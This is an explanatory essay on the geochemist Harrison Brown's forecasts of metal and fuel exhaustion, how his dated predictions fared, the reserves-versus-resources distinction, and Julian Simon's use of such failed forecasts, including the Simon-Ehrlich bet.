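# Harrison Brown's resource-exhaustion forecasts as a base rate for doom predictions

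## What did Harrison Brown predict in his books, and how did he judge the results?

Harrison Brown (1917–1986) was an American nuclear chemist and geochemist who wrote for four decades about weapons, population and the supply of fuels and metals. During the Second World War he worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Revelle (1994), in *Harrison Brown*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, records that Brown and a colleague found a way to separate plutonium from uranium by evaporating their fluorides. The project kept this method as a fallback and used liquid chemistry for the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. By December 1945 Brown had finished a book on the dangers of nuclear weapons, and he gave 102 lectures on its message within three months. He then studied meteorites at the University of Chicago. His student Claire Patterson measured the lead in meteorites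 and made the first close estimate of the Earth's age, 4.5 billion years. Brown moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1951 and later served twelve years as the Academy's foreign secretary. People who argue about predictions of catastrophe now know him mainly for a 1970 chart in *Scientific American* that dated the exhaustion of several metals, none of which has run out. He had made a more qualified case in his books of the 1950s.

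Arguments about running out of minerals depend on the distinction between reserves and resources. *Reserves* are the part of a mineral that has been located and can be mined profitably at present prices and with present technology. *Resources* include reserves, known deposits not yet worth mining, and deposits that geologists think exist but have not found. Resources can be much larger than reserves. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, the Shell geologist Hubbert (1956) estimated that the United States would yield 150 billion barrels of crude oil over all time. About 53 billion had been extracted by the end of 1955, which left 97 billion, but proved reserves were only 30 billion. For metals, *ore grade* is the share of an ore's weight that is the wanted metal. At a grade of 0.8 percent, a mine must dig at least 125 tons of ore for each ton of copper.

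### The Challenge of Man's Future (1954)

Revelle traces Brown's best-known book to the rapid population growth and technological backwardness that Brown saw in Jamaica, which he began visiting in 1949. Thorndike (1955), who reviewed the book for fellow physicists, wrote that Brown was interested in roughly the next ten thousand years.

Brown's argument in *The Challenge of Man's Future* starts from the claim that the Earth's resources can in principle support a very large population for a very long time, if one considers only technology and energy. He thought 50 billion people possible if they accepted crowding and unfamiliar food, 100 billion with floating islands and algae farms, and perhaps 200 billion if everyone also kept physical activity to a minimum. He added that he had no desire to live in such a world. Having made these estimates, he set aside the question of physical limits because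 he was worried about other problems.

Brown's predictions began with the declining quality of the remaining ores and fuels. Earlier generations had found copper crystals and coal on the surface, iron that was easy to mine, and plentiful oil at shallow depths. By 1954 miners were following seams deep underground and drillers were going down thousands of feet, often under the sea. Only an industrial society has the machines for such work, and it needed the easy deposits to build them. Brown thought fossil fuels would almost certainly run out within a period that is short on the scale of human history, after which industry would have to run on water power, atomic energy and sunlight. He saw no physical law against this change and thought society might manage it smoothly. But if a catastrophe stopped machine civilisation after the rich ores and fuels had gone, he wrote, it would "probably never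 again come into existence".

Brown's argument is stronger for fuel than for metals. Coal can't be reused once it is burned, but the iron and copper in an abandoned city would still be there, often purer than any ore. Survivors might lack the energy to rework that metal on a large scale, and perhaps that is enough for Brown's argument. But the exhaustion of mines doesn't justify his picture of a future almost without metals.

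Brown considered war the most immediate danger. He thought the next war might destroy industrial civilisation beyond recovery, or that civilisation might survive two or three more, but not an unlimited number. If it collapsed, people would lose the sanitation, vaccines and transport they had come to depend on, and the population would fall well below what farming alone could feed. It would then grow slowly to about five billion, the most he thought a worldwide agrarian society could support, with birth rates near the biological maximum and similarly high death rates.

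Brown thought that abolishing war would not be enough. Population growth also had to stop at some point, through either birth control or high death rates. He considered a world divided between rich industrial countries and poor agrarian ones unstable, and expected that either the poor countries would industrialise or the rich ones would eventually revert to farming. He estimated that bringing the underdeveloped regions to the level of prewar Japan would cost about 500 billion dollars over 50 years, and that feeding them properly would cost another 100 billion. He thought the West could easily afford its share but doubted that it would pay. Even if these efforts succeeded, he thought the organisation needed to keep a crowded industrial world stable might lead to a totalitarian state that nobody could overthrow.

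Most of these claims are conditional. Brown predicted war, collapse and a return to agrarian life if people failed to do certain things, and he closed by describing a decentralised, peaceful world that he thought worth trying for. *Men, Food, and the Future*, a 1954 review of the book in The Spectator, noted that a message of disaster must always contain the word "unless". Conditional warnings are hard to score because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, someone may have acted in time to prevent it.

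Brown gave few dates. He wrote that vigorous machine culture could not continue beyond "another century or so" without atomic or solar power, which puts the deadline around 2054. He estimated that, with a concerted effort, living standards for the poor two-thirds of humanity would take 50 years to rise markedly and another 50 to reach Western levels. He also judged, without giving a date, that poor countries had little chance of industrialising, but much of Asia has since done so.

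### The Next Hundred Years (1957)

Three years later Brown and two Caltech colleagues, the biologist James Bonner and the psychologist John Weir, returned to the subject in a series of talks to American industrial leaders, which became a book. Brown, Bonner and Weir (1957) warned at the outset that they were less likely to be right than forecasters at almost any other time, because the world was in rapid transition from farming to industry.

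Their chapter on materials, largely Brown's work, is about whether industry can keep using poorer and poorer ore. The average grade of copper ore in use had fallen since 1900 to about 0.8 percent, a sixth of its former level. Brown saw no point at which the decline would have to stop. He argued that even ore with 0.01 percent copper would yield its metal if chemists and engineers developed a process for it and there was enough energy to dig, move and treat the rock. The energy needed would be large, because at 0.01 percent a ton of copper takes 10,000 tons of ore, eighty times as much as at 0.8 percent.

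Lower-grade deposits tend to be larger, which helps. Time's *The Burgeoning Earth*, a report on one of the team's presentations, gives Brown's inventory for the limiting case, ordinary igneous rock such as granite. A hundred tons of it contain eight tons of aluminium, five tons of iron, 1,200 pounds of titanium and smaller amounts of manganese and chromium. Brown expected that industry might one day refine rock into 20 or 30 products. On this view a metal never literally runs out, but obtaining it takes more and more energy, so the supply of metals comes to depend on the supply of energy.

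Brown's answer was again granite. A metric ton of average granite holds about 4 grams of uranium and 12 grams of thorium. Complete fission of one gram of either metal releases roughly as much heat as burning three tons of coal, so a ton of granite holds the energy of about 50 tons of coal. Brown and his co-authors noted that quarrying, crushing and chemically treating the rock would use up part of this energy. Brown's student George Tilton found that dilute acid leaches most of the uranium out of crushed granite, and Revelle puts the energy in the metal a plant could recover from each ton at about 15 tons of coal.

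Brown and his colleagues imagined a distant future with no fossil fuels and seven billion people, each using energy equal to ten tons of coal a year, with nuclear power supplying 65 percent of the total. Even at the lower figure, the energy of 15 tons of coal per ton of granite, nuclear power's share would require about three billion tons of granite a year, which the mining industry could handle.

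The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every atom of uranium and thorium eventually splits. That requires breeder reactors, which turn the common forms of these metals into usable fuel. Ordinary reactors draw mainly on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, so the uranium in a ton of granite would give them less energy than a tenth of a ton of coal. *Which future should we prepare for, industrial or agrarian?* (2008) points out that governments have not perfected breeders partly because the reactors could help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Brown's claim about ore grades is therefore still physically sound but economically untested. He knew that what was physically possible might not be economical. Time described him and Bonner as optimistic "with qualifications", which included an enormous investment in research and construction.

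### How the dated forecasts fared

The 1957 book also made dated forecasts about oil, nuclear power and population, most of them hedged with "may" or "seems possible". Brown reviewed these forecasts in 1967 and again in 1977. In *The Next Eighty Years* (1977), he judged the team's record "pretty good" and listed two successes and one "major goof".

His most clearly successful forecast was about American oil. In 1957 the team thought it quite possible that domestic production would peak by about 1970, and it peaked in 1970. Production peaks long before the oil is exhausted, and Hubbert had explained the reasoning a year before the book. Output from a fixed stock starts at zero and must end at zero, and total output cannot exceed the stock, so production has to decline at some point.

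Brown wrote in 1977 that Alaskan oil would bring a temporary rise, but that for the contiguous states it was probably "downhill all the way". The forecast held for three decades. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, which reversed the decline in 2008, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). National output reached 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, by the revised figure in EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). No country has ever produced more in a year. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) reports that onshore output in the contiguous states was 11.3 million, more than the whole country's output of about 9.6 million in 1970.

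Hubbert's paper already described a smaller reversal of this kind. Oil production in Illinois peaked after discoveries based on surface geology, declined for about 25 years, and then climbed to a much higher peak in 1940 after prospectors began using the seismograph. A production curve can have several peaks, and a forecaster cannot tell from the method whether the latest one is the last.

Brown predicted that world oil production would peak in about 1990, but it kept growing for decades. The date depended on an estimate of the total stock, and such estimates were changing quickly at the time. Hubbert, for instance, raised an earlier figure for the Middle East from 155 to 375 billion barrels and called his own number a rough order of magnitude. Oil became scarce on world markets in 2026, but for reasons unrelated to depletion. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for September cites attacks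 on tankers and Saudi exports, an American blockade of Iranian oil, and sanctions.

The goof concerned what would replace oil. Brown and his colleagues had expected nuclear power to supply about a third of the world's energy by 2000, because projections showed its cost falling by half between the mid-1960s and some time after the mid-1970s. For a while, nuclear power seemed to be spreading even faster than they had expected. Bengelsdorf (1967), in *The Next Ninety Years*, a review of the ten-year proceedings, quotes Brown calling the rapid acceptance of nuclear electricity "a major revolution in the world energy picture". By 1977, Brown said the team had assumed that coal, oil shale and nuclear power would all develop quickly and that the move away from crude oil would be smooth, "and how wrong we were". He largely blamed public fear about the safety of reactors and the security of their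 fuel, which none of them had foreseen. Nuclear power's actual share of world energy in 2000 was well under a tenth.

A related misjudgement became visible only after his death. The 1957 book dismissed wind as of limited usefulness at best and large-scale solar cells as prohibitively expensive. In its October outlook, the EIA forecasts that wind and solar together will supply 19 percent of American electricity in 2026, and nuclear plants 18 percent. This error helps Brown's larger argument, because he had made the survival of industry depend on atomic *or* solar power.

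Brown also counted his population forecast as a success, which was generous. The team predicted five billion people by 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. From the 2.6 billion that Time gave as the starting point, the team expected growth of 2.4 billion, but the population grew by 3.5 billion. Brown had told the 1967 conference that growth rates greatly exceeded what "even the gloomiest pessimists" had imagined ten years earlier. In 1977 he wrote only that numbers were rising "somewhat more rapidly" than expected, and corrected the forecast to nearly six billion, which was close. The 1954 book was less accurate. *Listen to the Scientists! A Look Back at Harrison Brown* (2020) reports that it projected 6.7 billion people by 2050, a total the world reached in about 2008.

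A larger population did not bring the famine that a follower of Malthus might have predicted. In 1967 Brown believed hunger was far more widespread than it had been a decade before, because farm output had grown more slowly than he had hoped. Ten years later, a national study he chaired concluded that the world could feed ten billion people sustainably if research on crop yields succeeded and poor farmers could use the results.

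In 1977, Brown was most surprised by what the earlier books had left out. The 1957 team had said nothing about the environment because they tacitly assumed that people would deal with each problem as it arose. They had not discussed climate either, although they already suspected that carbon dioxide could eventually warm the planet. They had also treated development as a problem for poor countries, without asking how easily a rich one might break down. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 changed Brown's mind. It cut the energy available to the United States by only 4 percent for about three months, but it still affected the whole economy. Brown also calculated that about 7 percent of the American workforce, in trades such as trucking, power supply and telephones, could paralyse the country by stopping work. He now suspected that industrial society was far more fragile than the team had assumed in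 1957, which was close to his view in 1954.

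## What did the 1970 chart show, and why did the metals not run out?

In 1957 Brown saw no point at which miners would have to stop moving to poorer ore. Thirteen years later he published a chart with dates by which six metals would run out. The chart appeared in *Human Materials Production as a Process in the Biosphere*, his article for the September 1970 issue of Scientific American. The issue was republished that year as a book, *The Biosphere*. The magazine introduced the article as a piece about recycling, stating in its summary line that metals and concrete do not renew themselves, so people must devise cycles that conserve them and keep them from piling up as waste.

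The chart's dates come from descriptions by Ronald Bailey, Reason magazine's science correspondent, and a short phrase he quotes from Brown. In Reason's *Earth Day Turns 50* (2020), he reports that Brown expected copper to run out shortly after 2000, and lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver before 1990. In testimony to Congress in about 2004, Bailey had given the dates as 2000 for copper and 1990 for the other five. The difference hardly matters, because none of the six metals had run out by either date.

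Bailey writes that Brown's estimates allowed for the possibility that "new reserves will be discovered by exploration or created by innovation". If Brown's figures included those future reserves, he badly underestimated decades of discoveries. But he could also have meant those words as a warning that the dates would move later as new reserves appeared. Some arithmetic helps choose between these readings.

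### How to turn reserves into a date

The simplest exhaustion forecast divides reserves by yearly production. Call the reserves R and production P. If production stays constant, the reserves last R/P years. If production grows at a rate g, yearly output after t years is P·e^(gt), and total output over T years is (P/g)·(e^(gT) − 1). Setting that total equal to R and solving for T gives the lifetime:

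T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gR/P)

The best-known use of this formula is in *The Limits to Exponential Growth*, a chapter of *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote that book in 1972 as a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists and scientists. They took their data from the US Bureau of Mines, which put the world's known copper reserves at 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at the rate of use at the time. Use was growing by 4.6 percent a year, so gR/P is 0.046 × 36, or 1.66. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.98, and dividing that by 0.046 gives 21 years. Five times the reserves would last only 48 years, because by then people would be using copper nine times as fast.

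Meadows and colleagues did the same for 19 metals and fuels. Counting their lifetimes from 1970 gives these exhaustion dates for Brown's six metals:

| Metal | Growth in use (% a year) | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves | Brown's date, according to Bailey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4.6 | 2006 | 1991 | 2018 | shortly after 2000 |
| Lead | 2.0 | 1996 | 1991 | 2034 | before 1990 |
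| Zinc | 2.9 | 1993 | 1988 | 2020 | before 1990 |
| Tin | 1.1 | 1987 | 1985 | 2031 | before 1990 |
| Gold | 4.1 | 1981 | 1979 | 1999 | before 1990 |
| Silver | 2.7 | 1986 | 1983 | 2012 | before 1990 |

Brown's dates for copper, tin, gold and silver match those for constant use, and his dates for lead and zinc differ by a few years. His dates are far from those for fivefold reserves. So he probably allowed for little or no new ore, unless he also expected use to grow much faster than the Bureau of Mines did. That makes the caveat reading more likely, though Bailey's wording may be too imprecise to settle the question. For example, Bailey told Congress that *The Limits to Growth* had projected that known gold supplies would run out in 1992, but the table gives gold nine years.

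Other writers of the time reached similar conclusions about the same metals. Five months before Brown's article, Smith (1970), in *Buried treasure*, admitted that past predictions about mineral reserves had often been far off, but then wrote in The Spectator that tin and silver were "already sorely pressed". The research institute Resources for the Future made a more careful study, counting both known deposits and hidden ones for which geologists had specific evidence. According to Resources' *Population and Natural Resource Adequacy*, the institute still found that the world's lead and zinc reserves looked too small to meet high demand up to 2000.

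### What happened to the six metals

Companies still mine all six, and each has an entry in *Mineral commodity summaries 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the US Geological Survey (USGS). The table below compares the reserves that Meadows and colleagues used with the 1974 and 2019 figures that Bailey collected. The "years of supply" are reserves divided by yearly use or production, and those for 2004 come from Bailey's testimony. The last column roughly estimates how much metal people have used since 1970 by dividing fifty years of use at the 1970 rate by the reserves known in 1970.

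| Metal | Reserves 1970 (tons) | Reserves 1974 (tons) | Reserves 2019 (tons) | Years of supply, 1970 | Years of supply, about 2004 | Fifty years' use ÷ 1970 reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 308 million | 417 million | 830 million | 36 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Lead | 91 million | 132 million | 83 million | 26 | 23 | 1.9 |
| Zinc | 123 million | 236 million | 230 million | 23 | 25 | 2.2 |
| Tin | 4.3 million | 10 million | 4.7 million | 17 | 23 | 2.9 |
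| Gold | 11,000 | 41,000 | 54,000 | 11 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Silver | 171,000 | 187,000 | 560,000 | 16 | 14 | 3.1 |

Even if use had not grown, fifty years of consumption would have exceeded the 1970 reserves of every metal on the list, and would have been more than four times the reserves of gold. Yet by about 2004, the remaining reserves would last roughly as long as the 1970 reserves had seemed likely to last.

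Between 1974 and 2019, lead reserves fell by more than a third, tin reserves by more than half, and zinc reserves slightly. But the change depends heavily on the starting year. Between 1970 and 2019, lead reserves fell only a little, tin reserves rose slightly, and zinc reserves nearly doubled. Tin reserves more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, and gold reserves nearly quadrupled. Prospectors can't have found that much metal in four years, so the statisticians had probably changed what they counted.

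Falling reserves are also weak evidence that a metal is running out, because a company that expects to sell less of a metal has less reason to look for more of it. In a study for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), John Tilton, a mineral economist at the Colorado School of Mines, found that output of both lead and tin had been shrinking.

### Why reserves keep being replaced

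The early dates were wrong because they were calculated as if R were the whole supply, not because growth was overestimated. Even if annual copper use had stayed at its 1970 level, that year's reserves would have run out in 2006. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016) argue in *Mineral resources* that many forecasters have made this mistake, confusing reserves with "all there is".

Geologists were explaining the difference at the time. In 1974, USGS scientists wrote that any long-range assessment must distinguish reserves from other deposits that may eventually become available. According to another USGS report from the mid-1970s, people mine minerals far faster than nature can replace them, but they can create reserves from new discoveries or from deposits that were previously too poor to mine, though this takes a concerted effort.

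Companies prove reserves only a few decades ahead. To count ore as a reserve, a company has to drill and sample the deposit, and it pays for that work long before the ore earns anything. It would gain little by proving ore that nobody will dig for eighty years. Bailey compares mining companies to a householder who doesn't stock a lifetime's groceries. Dividing the food in her larder by what she eats each day would give a date for her starvation, but the date would move later every time she went shopping. A metal's R/P figure likewise mostly reflects how far ahead the industry plans.

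Price also changes the size of the reserves, even if nobody finds new deposits. Smith wrote that companies worldwide could produce just over three million flasks of mercury at 200 dollars a flask, which was about ten years' production. At 1,000 dollars a flask, Smith thought, production might continue for about fifty more years.

Sulphur, though not a metal, went through the whole cycle from shortage to glut within a few years. It was on the Resources for the Future list of minerals whose reserves looked inadequate. Resources' *Off the Critical List*, written in about 1971, describes how high prices during a mid-1960s shortage led companies to reopen old mines and sink new ones. Steelmakers switched to hydrochloric acid for cleaning metal, and some fertiliser makers switched to nitric acid. Then Canadian companies began producing much more natural gas from sulphur-rich fields, and they had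 to remove the sulphur before they could sell the gas. Canada's sulphur output doubled between 1966 and 1969, and by 1970 the price was around half its peak. Nobody could have predicted this by dividing sulphur reserves by production, because the new supply came from another industry.

Copper supply responded less dramatically. High prices in the 1960s set off a search that found deposits in the Americas, Yugoslavia, Iran, the Philippines and New Guinea. Companies planned to add nearly two million tons of yearly capacity between 1970 and 1973, about a third of their 1969 capacity. Larger earth-moving machines let them mine very low-grade deposits at a profit. According to the article in Resources, prophets of copper exhaustion "have had again and again to push back their timetable" as finds raised reserves and substitutes reduced demand. But the article is much less optimistic about copper's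 long-term prospects than about sulphur's, and identifies no new source of copper on the scale of the sulphur in natural gas.

The same process continues. USGS's *Copper* (2026) reports that shutdowns and lower ore grades affected production at several American mines in 2025. That year, a new copper mine opened in Arizona, and companies started up a smelter in Georgia and a refinery in Kentucky, both of which process scrap.

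Anyone who repeated the calculation after Brown's dates had passed would have been wrong again. According to the figures in Bailey's testimony, known reserves would have lasted 14 years for silver and 16 for gold at the mining rates of about 2004. Silver would have run out in about 2018 and gold in about 2020, but neither did. The same calculation from today's reserves would again give dates within a few decades, and they would be equally poor predictions of when mining will stop.

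### The case for limits

The failure of these dates doesn't prove that supply will always keep up. Meadows and colleagues had a better argument than their table. They wrote that actual supply would depend on ore grades, costs, technology and substitution, and they built a computer model that included all four. They ran it for a metal like chromium, with reserves that would last 400 years at constant use. In the model, better technology at first kept the price low while use grew exponentially. Later the cost of finding and processing poorer ore rose faster than technology could reduce it, so the price climbed and users switched to other metals. After 125 years about 5 percent of the metal was left, and it was too expensive to mine. Doubling the initial reserves added only 20 years.

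The lifetime formula gives a similar result. With steady growth at a rate g, doubling the reserves never adds more than (ln 2)/g years. For copper at 4.6 percent that is 15 years, so discoveries would have to double the total again and again to keep pace. The mathematics is right, but growth slowed. At 4.6 percent a year, copper use would have multiplied more than ninefold between 1970 and 2019, but mine output only roughly tripled. The copper mined between those years and the reserves left in 2019 add up to something like four or five times the 1970 reserves, which is about what the fivefold calculation allowed for. That calculation had copper running out in 2018, but in 2019 more than half of this copper was still in the ground. The earliest dates failed because reserves were replaced, but slower growth in demand was just as important for the later ones.

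Meadows and colleagues concluded that most important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in 100 years if demand kept growing exponentially. Nobody can score that forecast until about 2072. It is also more plausible than a forecast of the date a metal will run out, because it predicts high costs rather than exhaustion.

Skinner (1979), a geologist at Yale, gives a physical reason in *Earth resources* why costs might rise sharply. In an ore, the metal sits in grains of its own mineral, which a mill can separate from the surrounding rock. In common rock, the atoms of scarce metals are scattered through the crystals of ordinary silicate minerals. Crushing the rock doesn't free them, so a plant would have to break down the crystals, which takes far more energy. Skinner thought that industry might exhaust the traditional deposits of many metals and have to turn to common rock. Those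 metals included tin, silver, lead and zinc, four of the six on Brown's chart.

Brown had accepted in 1957 that mining poor rock would need a great deal of energy, and he expected nuclear power to supply it, so he and Skinner disagree largely about whether energy will be cheap enough. But Skinner's argument also casts doubt on Brown's assumption that miners could move gradually from rich ore to granite. Copper comes closest to fitting that assumption, because much of it comes from porphyry deposits, large bodies of rock with copper minerals spread thinly through them, where the available tonnage grows as the grade falls. Tin and silver don't follow this pattern, and the evidence for lead and zinc is ambiguous. For those metals there may be a wide gap between the poorest ore and ordinary rock.

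*Metallic Mineral Resources in the Twenty-First Century* (Patiño Douce, 2015) estimates that the world may need 5 to 10 times as much metal during the rest of this century as known ore deposits contain. Nobody can know whether the additional deposits exist until someone finds them, so the paper uses the sizes of known deposits to work out what the undiscovered ones would have to be like to meet that demand.

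Ratios of this size have occurred before. Adding fifty years of use at the 1970 rate to the reserves remaining in 2019 gives about three times the 1970 reserves for lead, four times for copper, zinc and tin, six for silver and nine for gold. But the quantities are now much larger. Five times copper's 2019 reserves would be more than four billion tons, over thirteen times the 1970 reserves. The industry has multiplied its reserves before, but that doesn't prove the Earth's crust holds enough rich deposits to do it again on that scale.

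Meinert and colleagues conclude that forecasts of copper production peaking within 20 or 30 years because of exhaustion are not valid. By their estimates, identified copper resources are twice what the world is likely to need up to 2050, which is enough to support that conclusion. They also cite estimates of undiscovered copper up to 40 times larger than the identified resources, but that figure is an upper estimate and has little bearing on tin or silver.

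In the longer run, the outcome depends on whether technology lowers the cost of metals faster than poorer ores raise it. Tilton (2019) holds that nobody knows which effect will be larger, and that neither optimists nor pessimists can prove the other side wrong. That seems right for the next few centuries, but it does not justify the 1970 dates, which people could have recognised as unreliable from the definition of reserves alone.

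Copper buyers in 2026 are worried about shortages, but for different reasons. *RANKED* (2026), a list of the largest copper mines on the trade site Mining.com, reports that the price rose 40 percent in 2025 and reached a record 14,500 dollars a tonne in January. It mentions the threat of American tariffs, disruptions at mines and expected demand from AI. Another concern is a shortage of sulphuric acid, which a fifth of the world's copper production uses. Shortfall forecasts based on such problems are about how quickly companies can open mines and process ore. Supply can fall short of demand for years while reserves grow.

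## How did Julian Simon and others use failed resource forecasts?

The economist Julian Simon (1932–1998), of the University of Maryland, gave the best-known explanation of why forecasts like the 1970 chart fail. He published it in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) and revised it in 1993 for a second edition. Later writers mostly kept his conclusion, that warnings of scarcity deserve little trust, and supported it with lists of failed predictions.

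### Simon's argument

Simon began by asking, in a draft chapter called *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity* (1993), what people would notice if copper were becoming scarce. He answered that they would see its price rise and keep rising. The shelves wouldn't suddenly be bare, because speculators would have stockpiled copper to sell later. He therefore measured scarcity by price relative to wages or other goods, rather than by tons in the ground. He allowed for exceptions, since governments can hold a price down and a cartel can raise it without any change in the cost of production, as the oil exporters did in 1973.

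He also thought the tons in the ground were the wrong thing to count. In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?* (1993), he pointed out that nobody can survey the whole crust, or say whether the copper dissolved in seawater should count. He compared known reserves to a shop's inventory, which is only what is on hand. People want copper for what it does, and glass fibre can also carry a telephone call.

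When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by using less, searching for new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling. According to Pooley and Tupy, in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, Simon expected these responses to leave the price lower than it was before the shortage. The usual claim, that high prices attract supply, is much weaker. It explains why a price stops rising but not why it should end up below its starting point.

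Simon relied on history for the stronger claim. An hour's work in the United States had bought more and more copper since 1800. Farming, mining and fuels together had shrunk from nearly half of American output in 1890 to 3.7 percent in 1988. He argued that a forecaster should extend a long trend unless something has changed, just as a gambler learns more from a horse's past races than from a vet's inspection of its bones. He saw no change that would end these trends, because technology seemed to be advancing faster than before.

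Simon concluded that natural resources are "not finite in any meaningful economic sense" and that forecasts based on known reserves are worse than useless. He added that alarms that contradicted long trends had been wrong far more often than simple extrapolations of those trends. He gave examples but no count.

Simon's historical premise, that metals had become cheaper relative to other goods, is weaker than he thought. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, including copper and tin, are not much different from their 1900 levels. Pooley and Tupy calculate that the working time an American labourer needs to buy the same metals fell by 87 percent between 1900 and 2019. Both findings can be true because almost all of that fall comes from wages rising much faster than prices.

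The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, so steady prices still count against the idea that these metals are running out. But extrapolating prices can also mislead. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade fitted curves to prices from 1870 to 1978 and concluded that minerals were becoming scarcer. Simon replied that a longer price series would show the opposite.

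Simon cited Harrison Brown by name to support his own argument that resources are abundant. In his chapter on failed forecasts, he describes Brown as a geochemist whom nobody would call a born optimist, then quotes him looking forward to a time when minerals "will cease to play a main role in world economy and politics". Simon dates the quotation to 1963, but his description of the source fits *The Next Hundred Years*, so he was probably using a later printing. He doesn't mention the 1970 chart in the chapter. His main example of the reserves mistake is *The Limits to Growth*, which estimated that aluminium, the most abundant metal in the crust, would last at most 49 years.

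### The bet with Paul Ehrlich

In 1980 Simon asked in *Social Science Quarterly* how often a prophet must be wrong before people stop believing him, according to a review from the Independent Institute. He was referring to Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

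Ehrlich and the scientists John Harte and John Holdren accepted, and Simon then cut the stake to 1,000 dollars. Ehrlich's group chose 200 dollars' worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides signed the contract on 6 October 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price was higher after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay if it was lower. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for 576.07 dollars and a sheet of metal prices, with no note, as Weeks (2014) recounts in *The Bet*.

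After inflation, the prices of all five metals fell. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, copper by about 20 percent, and nickel and chromium by only a little. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) puts the basket's total fall at more than 50 percent, while Pooley and Tupy put it at 36 percent. The lower figure is probably right, because it fits the changes in the individual metals. It also fits the cheque, if the bettors worked in 1990 dollars. To keep up with inflation, the basket would have had to cost about 1,576 dollars, and the 576-dollar cheque is 37 percent of that.

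Simon's win became a standard story in economics textbooks and in columns opposing environmental regulation. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested how much the win depended on the starting date by imagining the same bet beginning in every year from 1900, with equal amounts of money in each metal. They found that Ehrlich would have won most of these bets, and that the decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for his side. Pooley and Tupy, answering an earlier version of the paper, measured prices against wages, which favoured Simon. They also applied a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date.

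| Analysis | Periods | Prices compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods, 1900–2008 | consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Our World in Data | decades since 1900, each metal separately | consumer prices | about even |
| HumanProgress | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | wages | Simon wins 54.2% |
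| HumanProgress | the 73 of these that did not end in wartime | wages | Simon wins 69.9% |

The last result depends on treating the War on Terror as a war, which removes many periods that ended during the commodity boom after 2000.

Kiel and colleagues showed that Simon was lucky in his decade, but not that metals were becoming scarcer. The terms of the bet favoured Ehrlich whenever prices were volatile. If one metal doubles in price while another halves, 200 dollars' worth of each becomes 400 and 100 dollars' worth, so the total rises from 400 to 500 dollars and Ehrlich wins. If the first metal then halves in price and the second doubles over the next decade, both return to their original prices, but Ehrlich wins a new bet on the same terms. He could therefore win every bet without any long-run rise in prices. The 99 periods also overlap so heavily that they contain only about ten separate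 decades, too few to distinguish 62 percent from even odds.

### What the bet could test

The bet was a fair test of one of Ehrlich's predictions. He wrote in 1976 that before 1985 humanity would enter "a genuine age of scarcity", with accessible supplies of many key minerals facing depletion. If that had happened, metal prices should have risen in the 1980s. The bet also tests Brown's chart, because both included tin. Traders who expected tin to be gone before 1990 would have hoarded it and driven up its price, but the price collapsed.

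Ten years was too short to test the two men's long-run views, because recessions, cartels and speculation all move prices over a decade. Meadows (1991), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported the view that Simon had been lucky because a jump in oil prices had pushed metal prices to a peak in 1980. She also described the objection that prices barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. On that view, Ehrlich should have bet on ore grades or the effort needed to find the next deposit.

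Simon would have answered that speculators see a shortage coming and raise the price early. But prices reflect what buyers expect, and in a panic they may expect a shortage that never comes. In one of Simon's own examples, Japanese buyers feared shortages of everything after the 1973 oil embargo and bought copper, iron ore and other materials at high prices. They were soon trying to escape their contracts, and cut raw-material imports nearly in half.

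Ehrlich did not change his mind. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. He said he worried more about the planet's declining ability to absorb human damage, which metal prices don't measure.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, on matters such as fisheries, firewood, farmland per person and deaths from AIDS. Caplan explains in *Truth Serum* that Simon refused them all because they didn't measure human welfare directly. Simon compared them to betting on the condition of an Olympic track when he wanted to bet on the athletes' performances. Three researchers later found that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the bets and Simon one, with three unclear. On the measures Simon preferred, including life expectancy and food supply, he would have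 won nearly everything. The two results are compatible, since wild fish can become scarcer while people eat more farmed fish.

### How the chart spread

The chart later circulated through Ronald Bailey's *Earth Day, Then and Now*, published in Reason in 2000 for the thirtieth anniversary of Earth Day. Bailey listed it alongside predictions of famine, smog and a new ice age. He concluded that the prophets of 1970 were "not simply wrong, but spectacularly wrong", and that environmentalists in 2000 were making similar mistakes. Like Simon, he treated falling prices as proof of growing abundance.

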